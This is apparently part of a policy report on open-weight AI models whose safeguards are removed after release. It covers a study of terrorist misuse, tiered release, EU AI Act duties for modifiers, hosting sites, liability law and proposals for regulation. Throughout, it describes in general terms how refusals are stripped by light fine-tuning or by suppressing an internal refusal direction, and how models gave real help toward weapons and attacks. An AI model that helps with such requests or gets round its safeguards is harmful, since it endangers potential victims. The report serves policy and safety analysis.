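### Evidence on misuse

The July 2026 pilot study of terrorist misuse made part of the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues had found missing. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. They ran equivalent web searches with an AI agent, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and judged how much each model's answer added to it.

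About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search provides. Fifteen of the models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public information. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. Changing only the stated reason for a request could raise compliance from 17% to 42%.

Other people had deliberately removed the refusals from two of the 27 models. These two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are too few for a general estimate, but the result agrees with the experiments on fine-tuning.

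In the marginal risk argument, these findings weaken the objection that a model only repeats what a search engine can find. But they also suggest that many models will help without any tampering, in which case removing refusals adds less risk than it would to a model that always refused. The study's safest models included Anthropic's closed model Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi. Before anyone modifies a model, the developer's care therefore seems to matter more than whether the weights are public. After modification, only a closed model has a provider that can notice the misuse and stop it.

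The test may understate the danger, because the researchers asked each question once, with no follow-up or jailbreak, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse they had identified. But they graded text and did not measure whether the answers would help anyone get further with a plot. They also counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. This is strong evidence that attackers use AI, but the total doesn't show how many of these plots and attacks involved a tampered open-weight model or would have failed without one.

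The study recommends that developers try to remove their own safeguards before releasing a model, and report the results. Its author knew of no major open-weight release with such a published test, although OpenAI had published one for gpt-oss a year earlier.

### Releasing models in tiers

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. The levels in between include staged release, hosted services and downloadable weights. OpenAI used staged release for GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four successively larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse.

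A tiered rule could base access to a model on what it can do after someone removes its refusals. If the model added little to existing risk, the developer could publish the weights at once. If its abilities were uncertain, the developer could first offer it as a hosted service, then give the weights to vetted researchers and security companies, and publish them some months later if no serious problem appeared. If the model were clearly dangerous, the developer would keep the weights private. According to the terrorism study, a controlled release, or none, may likewise be the proportionate response when a model is very capable and its safeguards can be removed.

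Waiting to release a model's weights helps only if people use the time to test for the dangers that the release would create. A hosted service shows how customers misuse a model through prompts, but not what they would do with its weights, so the vetted researchers would have to fine-tune the model themselves. The delay would also give software companies time to fix flaws that the model can find.

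Vetted people who receive a model's weights may leak them. Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A smaller group reduces the risk of a leak but also does less testing.

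Every stage before publication, including a hosted one, makes users wait longer for the benefits of open weights. Hedlin points out that open-weight models are often cheaper, and that businesses and researchers value being able to modify them and keep private data on their own systems. Researchers also need the weights to study refusals inside a network, as Arditi and colleagues did, so whoever does the vetting decides who can do that research. Countries without a leading AI company would depend on a foreign provider for longer.

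The costs would also fall unevenly on developers, since a large company can afford to host a model for months before publishing it, but a small one may not have the servers. Selective access can also favour companies that officials already know. Stan reported that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions of the August framework.

Tiers would also protect people less if other countries ignored them. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would leave the world with more dangerous ones. Instead of restricting release, he proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that deliver open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety. But if the government measured only how often the unmodified model refused harmful requests, it could spend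 the money on safeguards that anyone could cheaply remove.

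## Who is responsible for safeguards after release

In early October 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face took down a modified copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The uploader had removed the model's refusals and advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. A month later, the same uploader was still offering another copy of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The uploader said this copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

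A model fine-tuned after release passes from its developer to whoever modifies it, then to a hosting site, often to a cloud provider that rents out computing power, and finally to a user. Each could prevent some of the harm, but their legal duties differ and few of them gain much by doing so.

### The original developer

Z.AI had the most control over GLM-5.3 until it published the weights. Before then it could filter dangerous material out of the training data, test the model after fine-tuning, or withhold it. Afterwards it could do little more than warn people, enforce its licence and stop distributing its own copies.

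The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, must assess and reduce that risk, even if the company is based outside the EU. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2025) says this duty lasts for the model's whole life, and that a company can't escape it by arguing that its safeguards have already made the model safe.

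A lifelong duty is hard to carry out for an open-weight model because the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Most of the useful work therefore has to happen before release.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

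Without that threat, developers have limited incentives to make safeguards last, as Casper and colleagues observed. Stronger safeguards can make the model worse for every customer, while most of the benefit goes to potential victims of misuse, who aren't customers. Z.AI let outside partners test GLM-5.3 before release but hasn't said whether anyone fine-tuned it.

### When a modifier takes over the developer's duties

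A downstream modifier is a person or company that changes a model someone else developed. The AI Act does not specify when a modifier becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes this has happened if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

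The guidelines include a standard estimate of training compute for large language models:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in Meta's 2023 family, has about 7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.8 × 10²². The table compares it with two amounts of fine-tuning on the same model: the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, and 250,000 tokens, which is more than enough for a few hundred short examples.

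| Training of Llama 2 7B | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 3 times as much |
| EU threshold for a modifier | 667 billion | 2.8 × 10²² | Equal |
| Large fine-tuning attack | 300 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | About 1/2,200 |
| Small fine-tuning run | 250,000 | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | About 1/2,700,000 |

Fine-tuning doesn't usually change a model's number of parameters, so whether a modifier crosses the threshold depends on the amount of training data. The modifier would have to train the model on about a third as many tokens as its developer did. The experiments that removed refusals used between one and a few hundred examples.

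Llama 2 7B is useful for the arithmetic, but these rules probably would not cover it. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" only if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and Llama 2 7B falls just short. The gap is even wider for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which the rules clearly cover. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, so a modifier would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ to become its provider, which is more than the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk in a new model. Fine-tuning it on the same 250,000 tokens would take about one twenty-millionth of the computing a modifier would need.

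If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ when it doesn't. Neither threshold makes a practical difference to someone removing refusals.

The Commission set the bar this high to spare the many businesses that adapt models to their own work, and it acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify. It chose a relative threshold to treat people who modify small and large models alike. The amount of computing used is also a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, which matters for two of a provider's main duties, documenting the model and summarising its training data. However, removing safeguards takes so little training that the amount of computing is a poor indication of whether a model has lost them.

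Some methods, such as suppressing the internal direction that controls refusal, remove safeguards without any training, so they would score at or near zero on the numerical test. NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites research finding that, on Hugging Face, models altered this way now outnumber those whose safeguards were removed by other methods.

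### Whether losing safeguards could count by itself

The one-third test is only an indication, and a modification can also meet the general test by significantly changing a model's systemic risk. Someone who removed a very capable model's refusals could therefore become its provider even if they used very little computing power. On this reading, if GLM-5.3 counts as a model with systemic risk, the person who removed its safeguards might have had to notify the Commission and assess the new model's risks.

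There are two reasons to doubt that the Commission would take this view. First, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and it mentions only the one-third test. Second, the guidelines treat a highly capable model as posing systemic risk whatever safeguards it has. A lawyer could argue that if refusals don't lower the risk when a model is classified, removing them doesn't raise it. But the same guidelines weaken that argument by accepting safeguards as a way to reduce the risk after classification.

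The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes some of the uncertainty to the Act's failure to define an AI model, which makes it hard to tell when a modified model counts as a new one. As a result, some modified models may fall outside the rules.

Many modifiers would avoid regulation even under the broader reading. To count as a provider, a modifier must supply its model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for the model. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot clearly does this, but a hobbyist who uploads a model under a false name may not. Even if the hobbyist did count as a provider, the Commission would have to find them to enforce the rules.

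If a modifier doesn't become a provider, somebody else may have to answer for the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines don't specify who, but takes them to imply the original provider. The Commission's reasoning gives this reading some support. The Commission shifts responsibility to the modifier after a very large modification because the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. But a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, because researchers have been publishing demonstrations since 2023.

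Orrick notes one likely exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name. It also advises developers to protect themselves by contract. They can require customers to report modifications, allow audits, limit what they change and pay any fine that results from their breach. These terms could work between two companies that know each other, but an anonymous downloader can ignore them.

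Such terms may also conflict with open licences. The AI Act's exemptions for open models apply only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. A developer that restricted modification could lose the exemptions, although the guidelines allow reasonable safety terms. Developers of models with systemic risk don't get these exemptions, so they wouldn't lose them by forbidding users to remove refusals.

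When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's own service, it is unclear which of them has modified the model, because the customer supplies the data but the company does the training. The Commission would decide case by case, partly according to who controls the weights. This criterion suggests that the company is the modifier, since it controls the weights. The company can also test the result.

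### The hosting site

Hugging Face can't prevent anyone from altering a model, but it can make the result harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is different. Most people who want such a model would probably rather download it than alter one themselves.

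NPR counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered to suppress refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 in July 2026, using a broader set of tags for models without safeguards. Both counts are of uploads, so they can include several copies of one model in different formats, and they leave out models whose uploaders didn't use the tags. They also don't show how many people use the models. The counted models are about 0.2% of the 3 million that Hugging Face hosts.

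Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is whoever developed and uploaded it, not the site that stores it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to deal with reports of illegal content, but a model isn't illegal merely because it doesn't refuse requests. Most of what Hugging Face does about these models is therefore voluntary.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that their models could produce child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts.

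Whether the policy covers a model without refusals depends on what "designed to" means. Removing a model's refusals makes it answer requests for help with a cyberattack, but also with fiction, medical questions and legitimate security work. The model that Hugging Face removed in October had its purpose in its name. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed that model and left others up, including another version of GLM-5.3 whose description says it was built for offensive cybersecurity.

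If Hugging Face judges models by their advertised purpose, an uploader can comply by changing the description without changing the model. Judging models by what they do would be fairer, but Hugging Face would have to test thousands of them for dangerous abilities, many of which are expensive to measure. A simpler rule would cover any altered version of a model above a certain level of ability. The site could require identification before a download or leave these versions out of its search results. Either step would inconvenience honest researchers, but they could still get the models.

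Hugging Face currently relies heavily on users to report problems. According to its *Moderation* page, a user who reports a model must give a reason, and the report opens a public discussion. This makes the process transparent, but it also alerts the uploader to the complaint, and people may hesitate to accuse a popular uploader in public.

Removing models could hurt Hugging Face's business, which depends on developers trusting it to keep their work available. Pressure from other companies can outweigh that risk. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that imitate real people after payment processors objected. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users then copied the models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find for a while, but they stayed available because Hugging Face accepted them.

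Nvidia may soon have to make these decisions. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promised to keep the site open to models "from every model builder" and expected Nvidia's resources to improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. He didn't mention models with their safeguards removed. Nvidia can afford more moderators, but it also sells the chips that run open models, so it gains when people use more of them, and it has publicly campaigned for open weights.

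### Cloud providers and users

GLM-5.3 and its rivals are too large for an ordinary computer, so many people who want to run a modified version have to rent processors from a cloud provider. The provider could refuse to run a model it recognises as altered, or close the account of a customer who uses one for crime. Amazon's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, already forbid customers from violating the security of a computer system or using one without permission.

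A cloud provider would have to inspect what its customers run to enforce such terms early. Businesses pay for privacy, so they would object and could switch to a provider that doesn't inspect everything. Providers also earn money from every hour of computing, whatever its purpose. They are therefore more likely to act on a complaint or a police request than to search for altered models. They have no control over models small enough to run offline on a laptop.

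The user decides whether the model does any harm. Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, and the developer's acceptable use policy may forbid them too. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that companies enforce such policies unevenly.

NPR found some evidence of how people use altered models, mostly from claims made online. Several people said they had used them to produce pornography, and one member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives for an attack on a building. Legitimate users include security researchers, who study attacks with these models, and police, who can use them to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that AI models are tools like search engines and objected to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask.

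Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 study found the direction that controls refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should host the altered models.

Some users don't know that anyone has altered the model. In Qi and colleagues' example, students use a school chatbot that accidentally lost some of its refusals during fine-tuning. The students and their parents can't be expected to check the chatbot, so the company that fine-tuned it has to.

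### Liability for harm

Qi and colleagues asked who is liable if a developer trains a model to refuse, someone else removes the refusals by fine-tuning, and the modified model causes harm. In 2023 they thought it unclear that anyone would be liable. If someone were liable, the fine-tuning might still break the causal link between the original developer and the harm, assuming that nobody could have used the original model for the same purpose.

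That assumption won't always hold, because the July 2026 study of terrorist misuse suggested that many models help without tampering. If the original model would have given the same help, the developer can't easily blame the person who modified it.

When the modification did enable the harm, liability would depend largely on foreseeability. In American and English negligence law, someone else's later act is less likely to break the chain of causation if the defendant should have expected it. A developer that publishes a capable model today knows that people will remove its refusals, probably within days. But courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for someone else's deliberate crime or for a product that someone has substantially altered. A developer could also point out that it trained the model to refuse and that the criminal had to undo that training.

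The developer's position is weaker when an honest company removes refusals by accident. Fine-tuning with Meta's own recommended settings weakened Llama 2's refusals, though Meta had also told companies to test their fine-tuned versions. Qi and colleagues held the company that fine-tunes responsible, and wrote that a firm making a tutoring app should invest as much in safety as the original developer did.

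No court appears to have ruled on who is liable when someone removes a model's safeguards. The nearest American example is a lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed, including one that treated Google as the supplier of a component. If other courts agree, a company could be liable for a model inside another company's product. But the case didn't involve anyone removing safeguards, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the ruling.

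Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law explicitly covers modifiers, which helps someone suing the company behind a fine-tuned chatbot. Defendants can still make other arguments about causation and shared fault. A developer can still blame a modifier, so Qi and colleagues' question remains open.

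California and New York have also passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Large developers must publish their safety plans and safety information about new or substantially modified models, and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither law specifies how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand or imposes duties on someone who removes a model's refusals on a small budget.

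The EU has gone further on compensation with its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others is liable as a manufacturer. The original manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. If the product is a fine-tuned model, an injured person could reply that the original model was already defective because fine-tuning could remove its refusals so easily. A court would have to decide whether a safeguard that fails after fine-tuning on ten examples is defective, or whether no safeguard could reasonably be expected to do better.

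The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so many uploaders on Hugging Face could be exempt. Companies that build products on altered models would not be.

### Who does the research and who pays for it

If no company has a strong reason to develop lasting safeguards, others have to do much of the work. University researchers ran many of the early experiments. Qi and colleagues had support from the US National Science Foundation, the US Army's AI institute and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. They used free credits from OpenAI to remove its model's refusals, and shared the results with the company before publication.

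Non-profits and government bodies, including FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and Canada's National Research Council, have since taken on more of the research. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with the UK institute on the models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance*. Among developers, OpenAI and Microsoft have published studies.

Outsiders are well placed to find weaknesses because they have no product to protect, but they are less able to fix them. Data filtering has to happen before pretraining, and only a few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model. Nobody outside a major developer can easily test whether filtering works on models a hundred times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer could include this test in a training run it had already planned, but it would need a second, unfiltered model for comparison.

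Some grants cover research on tamper resistance. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, including work on robust unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge so that fine-tuning can't easily restore it. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute opened a £5 million fund that included research on safeguards. Neither programme was devoted to tamper resistance, and both were small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

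More funding alone wouldn't make developers adopt a defence that makes their models slightly worse or more expensive. It would achieve more if developers also had to report how their models behave after fine-tuning, because they could then benefit from using a better defence.

### Proposals for assigning the duty

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three approaches for the EU and the UK. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. The table also includes the EU's computing threshold and a 2025 proposal, described in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, to judge a modified model by how much its behaviour has changed.

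| Proposal | Who would have the duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Modifiers that do a very large amount of training | Misses cheap removal of refusals |
| Test of changed behaviour | Modifiers whose model behaves very differently | Somebody has to test each modified model |
| Duties on original developers | The developer, mostly before release | Developers can't foresee every modification |
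| Targeted duties on modifiers | Modifiers likely to raise the risk too far | Hard to enforce against anonymous people |
| Guidance and liability law | Whoever a court finds at fault | Mostly takes effect after the harm |

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a modifier can calculate before starting whether the work will exceed it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers can avoid the rules by using techniques that increase a model's capabilities with less training compute. People who remove refusals don't need these techniques because they already use far less compute than the threshold.

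Testing a model's behaviour would catch fine-tuning that removes its safeguards. A regulator could, for example, treat a model as new if its refusal rate on a standard set of dangerous requests fell by more than a set amount. Honest companies might welcome a clear test, especially if the developer supplied it with the model. But a company would have to run the test after every round of fine-tuning, and the result would depend on which requests were used and how the answers were graded. The rule would also need an exception for models that rarely refused such requests before fine-tuning.

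Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will be necessary. Developers are far fewer than modifiers and generally have the money and expertise to act. They also know what went into the model, which a modifier often doesn't. But developers could respond to such rules by forbidding useful modifications or by not publishing weights at all.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The original developer would have remained responsible for versions that others fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while larger modifications could have made the modifier responsible instead. The EU guidelines divide responsibility in a similar way but only imply the developer's share.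 Opponents of the bill argued that it would discourage open releases, because no developer could answer for everything that others did with its weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Holding developers responsible is hardest to defend if they must guarantee that refusals will survive fine-tuning, because no known method can guarantee this for a capable model. A duty of reasonable care is less demanding. A developer could meet it by testing how dangerous the model becomes after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and publishing the weights only if the risk is acceptable.

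Williams and colleagues would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They suggest testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. The law can also target a particular use. In 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess or supply AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. This avoids burdening ordinary businesses. The approach would be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model's legitimate and criminal uses there are often the same.

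Requiring companies that fine-tune models for the public to do some light safety testing would probably prevent many accidents. These companies operate openly, so regulators can find them, and most would rather fix a faulty chatbot than defend a lawsuit. Small companies may lack the skill to design a safety test, but developers could publish one with each model, and fine-tuning services could run it automatically.

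The same duty would have no effect on anonymous uploaders. Hosting sites are much easier to regulate than these uploaders, and could still limit how widely their models spread. None of the approaches that Williams and colleagues compare gives hosting sites a duty of their own. A rule that covered only the largest site would send some users to other sites, as Civitai's ban did, but a modified model is less dangerous when it is harder to find.
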